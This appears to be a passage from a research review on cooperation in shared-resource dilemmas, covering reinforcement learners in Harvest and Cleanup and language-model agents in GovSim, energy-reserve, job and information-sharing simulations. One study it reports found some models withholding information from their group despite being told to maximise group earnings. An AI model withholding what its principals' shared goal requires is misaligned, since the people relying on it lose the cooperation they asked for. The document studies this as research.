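|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | never grows back |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

An agent that strips a patch of apples gains a few apples but ruins the patch for everyone for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps, which doesn't directly change either agent's reward.

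The twelve independent learners went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, they wandered and picked whatever apples they came across. The stock stayed healthy, and the group collected almost as much as it ever would. Then the agents became good at finding apples. At the low point, around the 1,500th episode, they emptied the map about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.

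After that the harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level, because the agents had learned to shoot each other. They first did so when apples were very scarce, and later when apples were more plentiful too. Each hit temporarily removed an agent, which gave the apples time to grow back. For example, if each of the twelve agents were hit after every 50 steps in play, it would be away a third of the time, and on average only eight would be harvesting. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often emptied the map before the end of the episode, even after long training. *Gossip Agents* (2026) still attributes sustainability in Harvest to exclusion, not voluntary restraint.

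In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested there sustainably. It stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others but collected more apples, because the others stripped the rest of the map. Like the owner of a private fishery, it would bear the whole loss from overharvesting its patch.

Exclusion also made the agents unequal. Perolat and colleagues gave all twelve the beam again and built maps with walled regions. The harvest was most unequal where a region had a single entrance, which one agent could guard. On the basic single-entrance map, the first agent to learn to guard a region lost its advantage over time. Where one region was more fertile than the rest, the other agents never caught up. Inequality did not emerge on maps with several entrances or no walls.

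The Schelling diagram for shooting shows that the agents ended up fighting too much. Late in training, an agent did better with a policy of shooting than with one of not shooting, however many others shot. If all twelve agents follow this incentive, they all shoot, but the group collected the most when only five did. Because the group did best with some shooting, it is hard to say whether shooting in Harvest is defection. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), which studies groups of ten in Harvest, counts shooting as defection only if the target has not defected.

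Perolat and colleagues also trained a single agent on a much smaller map, and it learned to harvest sustainably. They had designed the twelve-agent map so that no agent could deplete it alone. Going from one agent to twelve therefore changed the resource as well as the number of agents, and they tested no group sizes in between. The beam provides better evidence about the effect of numbers, because it temporarily removes harvesters while the map stays the same. But it doesn't fully isolate that effect, since agents that shoot also control where others can go.

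### Remedies tested in groups of five

Researchers soon looked for ways to make the learners cooperate without driving one another out. Besides Harvest, they used Cleanup, a public goods version of the game in which apples grow only if agents keep a river clean. An agent cannot pick apples while it cleans, so each does better when others clean.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), they confirmed that the game Cleanup was a dilemma by preventing some agents from cleaning and giving the rest a small reward for the group's success. An agent did better by not cleaning when the other four cleaned, but the group did better when all five cleaned than when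 none cleaned.

Agents that disliked being ahead of the others did particularly well in Cleanup. In groups of five such agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many apples. This worked only if enough agents had the preference. Agents that disliked being behind were more useful in Harvest, and a few were enough, because they punished overharvesting immediately. Since the groups had five members, the results do not show how many such agents a group of fifty would need.

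In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) instead rewarded agents for influencing one another. Their method compares the probabilities of another agent's actions, given what the first agent did, with what they would have been on average if the first agent had acted differently. The bigger the difference, the larger the first agent's reward. In Cleanup, one agent learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so others could tell from its movements whether there were apples they couldn't see.

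The table gives the total rewards of groups of five agents. Jaques and colleagues took the figures for inequity aversion from the earlier work and reported results for their own methods at the best settings they found.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
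| Influence on predicted actions | 392 | 588 |

Every method did better than ordinary learning, but none was best in both games. The methods also require different information. Inequity-averse agents have to see one another's rewards. The first influence method needs access to the other agents' policies during training, but in the last one, each agent instead learns to predict the others' actions.

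A group's total reward can be high even when it is divided unfairly. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents to value the others' rewards almost as much as their own, the total reward rose in both games. But in Cleanup, every solution that scored more than 20 points left at least one agent with no reward.

In this version of the games, the beam took 50 points from its target and 1 from the shooter, instead of removing the target. The agents could deter one another but could not reduce the number of harvesters the way Perolat and colleagues' agents did. In some Harvest runs, however, one of the five agents never learned to pick apples, and the group's total was very high because only four were harvesting. Jaques and colleagues excluded these runs to avoid mistaking them for cooperation. The runs are useful as accidental evidence about the effect of the number of harvesters, because the map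 and its apples had not changed.

### Taking turns in groups of up to 64

Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, varied scarcity and the number of agents separately, using a simulated fishery instead of Harvest. In each step, an agent chose how much effort to put into fishing, from zero to a maximum. It could see only its own previous effort and catch, not the stock or the other agents.

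Danassis and colleagues' measure of scarcity can be read as a limit on fishing effort. If the agents' average effort stays constant, the stock survives as long as that effort is below a certain percentage of the maximum. At a limit of 50 percent, agents that fish at 40 percent effort can continue indefinitely, but agents that all fish at full effort deplete the stock at once. The researchers enlarged the fishery in proportion to the number of agents, so the same limit applied to a pair and to a group of 64.

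They also tested a remedy that changed neither the rewards nor the learning algorithm. Agents saw a number that counted from 1 to n and then started again, like the days of the week. The number had nothing to do with the fish, but agents could use it to fish on different days. The table gives the average number of steps before the stock ran out, up to a maximum of 500.

| Agents | 50% limit, no signal | 50% limit, signal | 70% limit, no signal | 70% limit, signal | 90% limit, no signal | 90% limit, signal |
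|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 463 | 500 | 499 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 8 | 482 | 500 | 499 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 16 | 240 | 496 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 32 | 2 | 120 | 71 | 500 | 275 | 500 |
| 64 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 31 | 53 | 500 |

Larger groups did much worse even though the supply per agent was the same. At a 90 percent limit, 64 agents had to hold back only slightly more than a tenth of their effort, yet without the signal they emptied the fishery after 53 steps. Scarcity also hurt groups of every size, and at a limit of 30 percent none lasted more than about five steps, with or without the signal.

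The effect of group size could arise because each agent bears a smaller share of the damage or because learning is harder among many other learners. Failing groups also had less experience to learn from, because an episode ended when the fish ran out and most of these groups trained for the same 5,000 episodes. The signal does not change the payoffs, so its success with 32 agents at a 70 percent limit suggests that difficulty in learning to coordinate caused at least part of the failure.

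With four agents and a 50 percent limit, two fished on odd-numbered days and the other two on even-numbered days. Without the signal, all four fished every day at about 40 percent effort. In another run, two agents with a three-day cycle each fished on one day, and neither fished on the third. Agents had nearly equal catches with or without the signal, unlike those of the agents in Harvest that guarded territories.

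The cycle grew longer as the group grew, so the results with the signal do not isolate the effect of group size. But when Danassis and colleagues tried cycles of 16 to 48 days with 32 agents, every length raised total catches, and the longest raised them most, so the agents do not need to know their exact number. The choice of learning algorithm may matter more, since another widely used algorithm never found a sustainable policy, with or without the signal.

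### Newer experiments and what changes with n

Opponent shaping, covered in the previous section, changes how agents learn, but most newer work on Harvest and Cleanup still changes what they value. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines concern for others' rewards with a preference for fairness. In Cleanup, pairs of agents with both preferences collected more than inequity-averse pairs, although they learned more slowly. Both agents cleaned, whereas inequity aversion mainly led the free-rider to leave some apples for its partner. Because the groups had only two agents, the result does not show that the method would improve on inequity aversion in a group of five.

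The dilemma in Harvest exists even with two agents. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports that each agent averaged a reward of about 0.3 per step when both harvested with restraint and didn't shoot each other, but only about 0.06 when both shot and stripped the apples. Its proposed method, which uses incentives between agents, also worked with twelve agents.

Guo and colleagues' SocialJax, a suite of nine simulated environments that includes Cleanup and three versions of Harvest, makes such comparisons faster. Agents train in it at least 50 times as fast as in an earlier suite, Melting Pot. In one version of Harvest, each room of apples has a single entrance that one agent can guard, while in another each room has two, so two agents have to cooperate to keep the rest out. The suite also counts the apples left on the map, which helps researchers distinguish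 restraint from a high harvest that will not last.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) varied the number of agents in both games. In Harvest, a single agent did best. Groups of two to four maintained good results in all five training runs, but larger groups eventually collapsed. According to the study, overharvesting hurts each agent less as the group grows, until the loss is too small to deter it. But the apples in Harvest are limited, so each added agent probably also left less for the others. Danassis and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by enlarging their fishery along with the group.

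In Cleanup, the same study found that rewards rose steadily with the number of agents, n, and never collapsed. But the researchers had multiplied the growth rate of apples by n/7, so 14 agents had twice the potential supply of seven. The rise therefore does not show that larger groups cooperated better, and the study notes that they may still have cleaned too little.

A group's total can also rise while fewer of its members contribute. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which tests current frontier models in more open-ended versions of both games, therefore measures how evenly agents share the cleaning. The effective number of cleaners is four if four agents each do a quarter of the work, but 1.9 if one does 70 percent and the others do 10 percent each. This number fell over successive trials for nearly every model, as more agents left the cleaning to others and picked apples. None of the models fully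 solved either dilemma.

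## Language-model agents sharing a limited resource

Reinforcement learners need many episodes to discover that a shared resource can run out, but a language-model agent can read this in its instructions and agree on a limit with the other agents. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests whether such agents can sustain a shared resource. Several later experiments build on it.

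### GovSim

Five agents, all running the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, and the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. A full lake can replace a catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. Over the 12 months of a run, each agent can catch 120 tons if all take 10 tons a month, but only 20 if the group empties the lake in the first month. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

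Suppose one agent takes 10 tons more than its share. The lake then regrows to 80 tons instead of 100, so the group has to catch 20 tons less the next month to refill it. If all agents share this cut equally, the one that overfished bears only part of it.

| Agents | Extra catch now | Own share of next month's cut | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
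| 5 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

If every ton of fish taken does 2 tons of damage, an agent that values next month's fish as much as this month's has no reason to overfish in a pair, but it does in a group of three or more, unless the others retaliate. This is the corrected version of Hardin's argument.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times in each version. The table shows the most successful models and one that failed.

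| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months | Average catch per agent (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 |

The other seven models in this comparison also failed every time, mostly in the first month. Discussion could not have prevented the first-month failures, because it begins only after the first harvest. For the four best models, which usually lasted until the first discussion, overuse rose by 22 percent when the researchers removed the discussions. In most conversations, the agents settled on a limit at or below what the resource could sustain.

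These agreements were fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a norm before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the average catch fell by almost half. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to fish less. The test combines a larger group with a greedier member, so it doesn't measure the effect of group size alone.

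### Repeating the experiment

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, lasted 12 months in every run. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month. GPT-4o underfished, catching only 71 of the 120 tons available to each agent, while the other two successful models caught nearly everything the lake could replace.

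They also mixed models in groups of five to test whether good managers could make up for bad ones. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent always lasted 12 months. GPT-4o-mini overfished at first, then cut its catch after the others objected. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted, and with three, the fish stock collapsed in the first month. Four GPT-4-turbo agents could not compensate for even one GPT-4o-mini agent and lasted less than four months on average. The result also matters for larger groups, because they are more likely to include an overuser when members are drawn at random.

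Curvo and colleagues then tested a reversed version of the problem, in which agents sharing a house had to spend effort clearing trash before the house became unlivable. The researchers describe the two problems as mathematically equivalent. Eight models that had emptied the lake also played this version, and five of them lasted 12 months in every run. The agents discussed taking turns, which they had not done when fishing. The outcome in GovSim therefore depends on more than the payoffs. Perhaps the models' training data contained more about housework rotas than about fishing quotas.

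Newer models still fail in GovSim under some conditions. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), five agents running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B played without talking. With an ordinary prompt that told them to reason before acting, they lasted just over three of the 12 months on average across the game's three versions, and between five and six in the fishing version. GPT-4o's agents could talk, so these figures don't show that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the worse model.

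### Changing the supply

GovSim's lake always regrows at the same rate. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) varied only the regrowth rate of its shared resource, an electricity reserve. Four copies of a model acted as electricity users with surplus power by day and unmet demand at night. After using their own batteries, they together needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night from the reserve. Each run began with the reserve half full, the level at which it regrows fastest.

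Each agent was told to keep its own supply going throughout the run. It was also told that heavy use could reduce the reserve's later capacity, but was not asked to protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see one another's past choices. The table shows how far the reserve was below its most productive level, averaged over 24 rounds and ten runs.

| Fastest possible regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
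|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The agents depleted the reserve whenever it could not regrow enough to meet their needs. At the lowest regrowth rate, 29 of the 30 runs ended with a practically empty reserve. The shortage was only 1.83 kWh, which the agents could have covered if each had given up less than half a kWh, under 5 percent of its nightly demand.

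At that rate, GPT-5.4-mini's early requests were only 4 percent above the maximum regrowth, compared with 11 percent for Grok and 48 percent for Gemini. But once a reserve is less than half full, it regrows more slowly as it shrinks, so even a slight excess can eventually empty it.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain the depletion, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four purely self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.95 would preserve the reserve even at the lowest regrowth rate. With a discount factor of 0.90, they would deplete it about as much as Grok did. The language models therefore acted like impatient users, although the researchers note that poor planning or a poor grasp of regrowth would look the same. More reasoning helped only Gemini, whose shortfall fell from 45.5 to 10.2 percent.

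An agent that holds back too much in these experiments loses some electricity, but in the simulation in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), it can starve. Each agent has to consume a fixed amount every round, and a run ends when the stock collapses or the first agent dies. Nobody tells the agents how their catch affects the stock or their payoff, so they have to infer it from results. They can also punish one another and vote on a rule for the group. The stock's growth rate is 0.2 in the harsh environment and 0.6 in the rich one, so the largest catch it can replace is three times as large in the rich environment.

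Gupta and colleagues first simulated groups of ten agents that followed simple fixed rules instead of using language models. Altruistic groups lasted longest in the harsh environment. In the rich environment, groups of half altruists and half selfish agents did best, and selfish groups avoided starving from catching too little.

Language models matched this pattern only partly. The researchers gave each agent an initial attitude, such as wanting to preserve the lake or to maximise its own catch. In the harsh environment, the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer when they started out altruistic, while smaller models collapsed early either way. In the rich environment, mixed groups were not consistently best. Smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish, because altruistic ones sometimes starved.

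The choice of model affected survival time far more than the agents' initial attitudes did. In the rich environment, the model accounted for 28 percent of the variation in survival time, compared with 2 percent for the proportion of altruists. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds regardless of their initial attitudes.

Supply can also fall when there is no stock to deplete. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small language models earn energy by answering exam questions, which the simulation calls jobs. They use energy for every word they generate, and larger models use more per word. Agents shut down when they run out of energy. Agents that solve the same job split the reward. Hansen and colleagues cut the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round.

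Cutting the number of jobs to six had mixed effects. When each agent tried to maximise its own energy, the three smallest models survived all 30 rounds with either number of jobs. With fewer jobs, one of the larger models lasted an average of 9.2 rounds instead of 14.0, but the other lasted 7.2 instead of 5.2. When the goal was to maximise the group's energy, two of the small models did better with fewer jobs, partly because they spent less energy deciding. Each setting had only five runs, and their results varied widely. Six jobs were also still enough for all five agents to have one each, so the cut mainly reduced their choice of jobs.

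The group goal had a stronger effect. Agents pursuing their own energy almost never donated any, while those pursuing the group's often did, mainly to revive the two larger models. But the agents misjudged where energy would be most useful. The larger models spent more than they earned, so the donations did not help the group, and some donors shut down as a result. In the original 12-job setting, no model earned as much energy as it spent under the group goal.

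### Selfishness, miscalculation and communication

These comparisons all varied the supply but kept the number of agents fixed. The effect of adding agents depends on why groups fail, and an empty lake can have at least three causes.

An agent with a selfish incentive overfishes even though it can predict the damage, because it bears too little of that damage to hold back. In GovSim, this incentive appears once three agents share the lake and grows as more are added. Miscalculation can cause overfishing even without a conflict of interest. A single agent that owned the whole lake could still overfish if it misunderstood how fish regrow.

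Piatti and colleagues tested this with separate questions about GovSim. When a model had to choose a catch without group discussion, it chose a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. Models that did better on this test also made the resource last longer in the full game, and the scores accounted for 92 percent of the differences in average survival time. This is only a correlation, and more capable models may be better at both negotiation and arithmetic. But it suggests that in many of the groups that failed, no member had worked out that it could gain by overfishing.

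The effect of adding agents depends on which mistake they make. An agent might divide the whole stock equally instead of only the 50 tons that will regrow. It might work out the 50 tons correctly but forget to divide by the number of agents. Or it might learn that 10 tons is a safe catch in a group of five and keep taking 10 in groups of other sizes. The table shows the total catch agents would attempt from a full lake if they all made the same mistake.

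| Agents | Correct share of each | Total if they divide the whole stock | Total if they forget to divide | Total if each takes 10 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 250 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 100 | 1,000 | 200 |

Dividing the stock among the agents empties the lake whatever the size of the group. Forgetting to divide does no harm when there is only one agent, but empties the lake as soon as there are two. A fixed catch is too cautious in small groups, correct for five agents, and disastrous for ten. If an experimenter tested only pairs and groups of ten, the effect of a fixed catch would look just like cooperation breaking down in larger groups.

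Yuan and colleagues observed the first mistake. In their method, before acting, each agent states first whether the group still needs to divide the work or resource, and then what the task requires of the team. With both steps, groups in GovSim lasted an average of 85 percent of the 12 months. Without the first step, they lasted 58 percent, and the researchers report that the agents divided the pool's full capacity, more than it can replace.

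Yuan and colleagues also found that selfish reasoning can make things worse. When agents inferred the intentions behind the others' actions before choosing their own, runs lasted only 16 percent of the 12 months, compared with 27 percent under the ordinary prompt. The researchers explain that agents who expect the others to harvest have a reason to harvest first.

### The cost of coordinating

The third cause is difficulty coordinating, which can make agents fail even when they want the same thing and understand the task. In another experiment by Yuan and colleagues, two agents had to collect eight items within ten steps, and if both reached for the same item, neither got it. Copies of one model tend to reason alike and so reach for the same item. The agents collected all eight items in 41 percent of episodes with an ordinary prompt, and in 99 percent when they used Yuan and colleagues' method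 to divide the items by role.

Yuan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any model. If N agents choose independently among K items with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different items is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N−1)/K)

The next table compares a fixed supply of eight items with a supply of four items per agent.

| Agents | Best chance with 8 items | Best chance with 4 items per agent |
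|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 21% | 58% |
| 10 | 0% | 29% |

Ten agents choosing among eight items can't avoid a collision because there are fewer items than agents. With four items per agent, or 40 in total, the chance that they all avoid each other still falls to 29 percent. Larger groups can therefore waste more through collisions even when the number of items grows in proportion to the group. Giving agents different roles removes this limit because they no longer have to choose with the same probabilities.

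Agents can also avoid collisions by talking, but talking can reduce how long they last. In each round of The Energy Society, every agent recommends an action for each agent, including itself, and sees all the recommendations. Five agents produce 25 recommendations, and twenty would produce 400. When Hansen and colleagues removed this discussion, the two larger models lasted much longer. With individual goals, one went from 14.0 rounds to 27.2 and the other from 5.2 to 15.6.

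Without the discussion, agents chose the same job about 21 times per run, up from 13 with individual goals and 9 with a group goal. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discussion was vital for coordination. But more agents also stayed active without it, so there were more of them to collide. In a separate test with discussion but no extra charge for larger models, all five agents stayed active throughout and collided about 20 times per run, almost as often as agents that could not talk. Part of the apparent benefit of discussion may therefore come from the smaller number of active agents. (Hansen and colleagues suggest that agents with plenty of energy took less care to avoid collisions, which could also explain the result.)

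Gupta and colleagues replaced conversation with a vote because conversations among many agents took too much computation. Each agent proposes a rule and then votes, which takes two calls to the model per round. Groups that could vote but not learn from successful peers lasted 27 rounds on average, compared with 16 for groups that could do neither. Each voter still has to consider a list of proposals that may grow with the group.

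### Failure when sharing costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studied coordination without scarcity or a social dilemma. Ten agents each held some of 100 pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete their tasks. Agents kept a copy of anything they sent, messages were free, and every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total earnings. A public list showed who had each piece.

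The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system requested every missing piece and agents decided whether to send it. In the other, agents made the requests and the system answered them. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the number a simple cooperative program completed.

| Model | Agents do both | Requests automated | Answers automated |
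|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash readily sent information but was bad at requesting it or completing tasks. o3 did nearly as well as possible once requests were answered automatically, so it could plan and finish tasks but didn't reliably supply what others needed. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information even though they gained nothing by doing so. A small bonus for sharing helped models that withheld information, while step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the performance of models that struggled with the task.

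The results for o3-mini suggest that the number of messages may matter too. When its agents made their own requests, they sent nearly as many truthful answers as they received requests. Performance fell from 50 to 17 percent when the requests were automated, even though automation should have made the agents' work easier. Perhaps they could not keep up with a system that asked for every missing piece in every round. If so, some of what looks like unwillingness to share is overload. This could get worse in a larger group if each agent receives more messages.

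A similar problem appeared in the guessing game from *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, where language models did worse in larger groups even though no player could gain by defecting. Punishing defectors would not fix such failures and could make them worse if agents punish others for honest mistakes or slow replies.

### Prompts that contain the answer

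If agents fail because they miscalculate, the prompt can include the answer. Piatti and colleagues tested this using what they call universalization, which means asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way, as a moral test. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a specific amount, which the simulation set to the sustainable limit. Groups lasted four months longer on average.

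In Curvo and colleagues' repetition, GPT-4o-mini went from emptying the lake in the first month to a perfect score, with an average catch of exactly 10 tons per agent per month. GPT-3.5 and both Llama-3 models also went from collapsing early to lasting the full 12 months, but two Llama-2 models still emptied the lake in the first month.

This does not clearly show a change in moral reasoning, because the sentence that raises the moral question also supplies the number that many models could not work out. An agent that treats that number as its quota would be expected to get a perfect score, as GPT-4o-mini did. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could ask some agents what would happen if everyone did the same, without giving a number, and give others the number without the question.

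Still, the sentence did not force agents to cooperate. A selfish agent could use the same number to work out how much it would gain by exceeding the limit, and most models did not do so. The agents may therefore have been willing to cooperate without the prompt but miscalculated. Because the prompt gave them the number, the result doesn't show whether they would have found a fair share themselves.

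Yuan and colleagues' method gives agents less help, since it covers how to recognise a resource they need to divide but not how much to take. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' agents received only a warning about heavy use and drained the reserve whenever it was scarce. These studies used different models and games, so they do not measure how much each kind of help contributes.

A prompt that gives each agent a quota also hides much of the effect of group size, because the experimenter has already divided the total harvest by the number of agents. Outside a simulation, somebody would have to know the stock, its growth rate and the number of users to set the quota, and would have to keep it up to date. If a sixth agent joins five that each have a monthly quota of 10 tons, and gets the same quota, the six will empty GovSim's lake in the third month even though they all follow their instructions.

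## Cooperation in large populations of language-model agents

Most experiments with language-model agents use ten or fewer, partly because each agent has to query its model for every decision. Willis and colleagues instead had models write whole strategies in advance, as computer programs. Each strategy for a 20-round game takes two queries, one for a description in plain words and one for the code. Running the game takes no further queries, so they could test groups of up to 256 agents.

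### Strategies written as programs

Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies with either a collective or a selfish attitude, using four words for each attitude, such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic". They collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, 9,216 in total.

The programs can respond to what happens in a game. In the public goods game, a typical collective program by Claude starts by cooperating and keeps cooperating as long as at least half of the others cooperated in the previous round. A typical selfish program by GPT starts by defecting, and defects permanently after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the others cooperated. If everyone in a group uses this selfish program, nobody ever cooperates.

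The exact word in the instruction also mattered. When the instruction in the common-pool game used the word "collective", all three models wrote programs closer to their selfish ones than to those they wrote for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

In each of the three games, if everyone cooperates, a player earns 2 points per round, or 40 in total. The table shows what one player would earn by defecting every round while all the others cooperated.

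| Game | Everyone cooperates | Lone defector, group of 4 | Lone defector, group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40 | 50 | 59 |
| Collective risk | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Common pool | 40 | 46 | 79 |

In the public goods game, a player gains more by defecting in the larger group because a contributor gets back only 3 percent of its contribution, compared with 50 percent in the smaller group. In the common-pool game, one player's overuse in the first round shrinks the next round's stock by 16 percent in a group of four and by less than 1 percent in a group of 64.

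The collective-risk game has a threshold of 2 contributors in a group of four and 32 in a group of 64. A lone defector earns the same in either group because the others still reach the threshold. But if everyone contributes with the same probability, the chance that one player's contribution determines whether the group reaches the threshold is at most 44 percent in the group of four and about 10 percent in the group of 64.

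Larger groups in this study therefore also face different incentives. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Willis and colleagues linked poor outcomes to larger populations and to a smaller relative benefit of cooperation.

### One generation of imitation

Users may switch to whichever assistant seems to serve other users best. Earlier work applied this kind of selection to language-model agents that interact in pairs. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could donate to one another. After each of ten generations, the better-earning half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. But newcomers wrote new strategies each generation, so cooperation could have risen or fallen even without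 selection.

Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model, an attitude and a program that matches both. One generation has five steps:

1. The users play in random groups of either 4 or 64 until each has played four games.
2. The simulation rescales each user's total earnings so that 0 is the least and 1 the most that a single player could earn.
3. Each user looks at one other user, chosen at random, and copies that user's model and attitude with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is how much more the other user earned. The probability is 50 percent if they earned the same and at most 73 percent.
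4. Each user has a 0.25 percent chance of switching to another model at random, and the same chance of switching attitude.
5. Users who have changed model or attitude draw a new program from the matching set.

Users do not copy the program, because they usually can't see exactly what strategy an assistant follows. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for 2,000 generations each and averaged the last 100 generations. The next table gives the welfare efficiency, which is the total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0 percent) to the best possible (100 percent).

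| Game | Group size | Welfare efficiency | Welfare if everyone defects | Users with a collective attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 65% | 0% | 40% |
| Public goods | 64 | 4% | 0% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 57% | 14% | 18% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 23% | 24% | 9% |
| Common pool | 4 | 91% | 0% | 56% |
| Common pool | 64 | 15% | 0% | 19% |

In the collective-risk game, the large groups' score of 23 percent is about as bad as if nobody had contributed. Universal defection in a group of 64 scores 24 percent, because it avoids the worst outcome, which is to fall one contribution short and waste every contribution made.

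If earnings had no influence on copying, the collective attitude's share would average 50 percent. Selection worked against this attitude in every case except the common-pool game with groups of four.

### Why the small groups did better

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains the better results in the public goods and common-pool games. If half of all users have a collective attitude, one in 16 random groups of four is entirely collective, while a group of 64 almost never is. Users in entirely collective groups can earn so much that others copy them, even if collective users in mixed groups earn less than selfish ones. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* cites Celiktemel and colleagues (2026), who found that prompts collapsed into defection when they evolved under individual selection but stayed prosocial under selection between groups.

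Because the groups are random, collective and selfish users have the same partners on average, so a collective attitude earns more than a selfish one only if those partners react to defection. This reaction weakens in larger groups, as it does among human conditional cooperators. One player's defection lowers the share of cooperators that each of the others sees by 33 percentage points in a group of four, but by less than 2 points in a group of 64.

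The success of small groups seems to depend more on responses within the groups than on some users' luck with partners. Averaging over more games should weaken any advantage that comes from luck, but when Willis and colleagues increased the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, welfare changed by no more than two percentage points in any condition.

In the common-pool game, the choice of model also affected the outcome. With groups of four, 84 percent of users ended up with Gemini, split about equally between selfish and collective attitudes. Gemini's programs preserved the resource in these groups even when all of them were selfish. When the researchers made users four times as sensitive to differences in earnings, the share of collective users fell from 56 to 12 percent, yet welfare rose from 91 to 94 percent, because 87 percent of users now had selfish Gemini programs. Small groups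 could therefore use the resource well with few collective users, perhaps partly because a lone defector in a group of four gains little from overuse, getting 46 points instead of 40.

Whether large groups failed depended on their instructions. In a separate test without selection, Willis and colleagues mixed collective and selfish programs written by the same model in groups of 4 to 256. Groups made up entirely of Claude's or GPT's collective programs achieved high welfare in the common-pool game at every size, although the programs could not communicate. Gemini's collective programs reached only 50 percent welfare in groups of 64. In the public goods game, welfare with Claude or GPT collapsed when about 40 percent of the programs were collective. Hundreds of programs can therefore preserve a shared resource if enough users request collective programs, but users who copy higher earners gradually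 switch to selfish ones.

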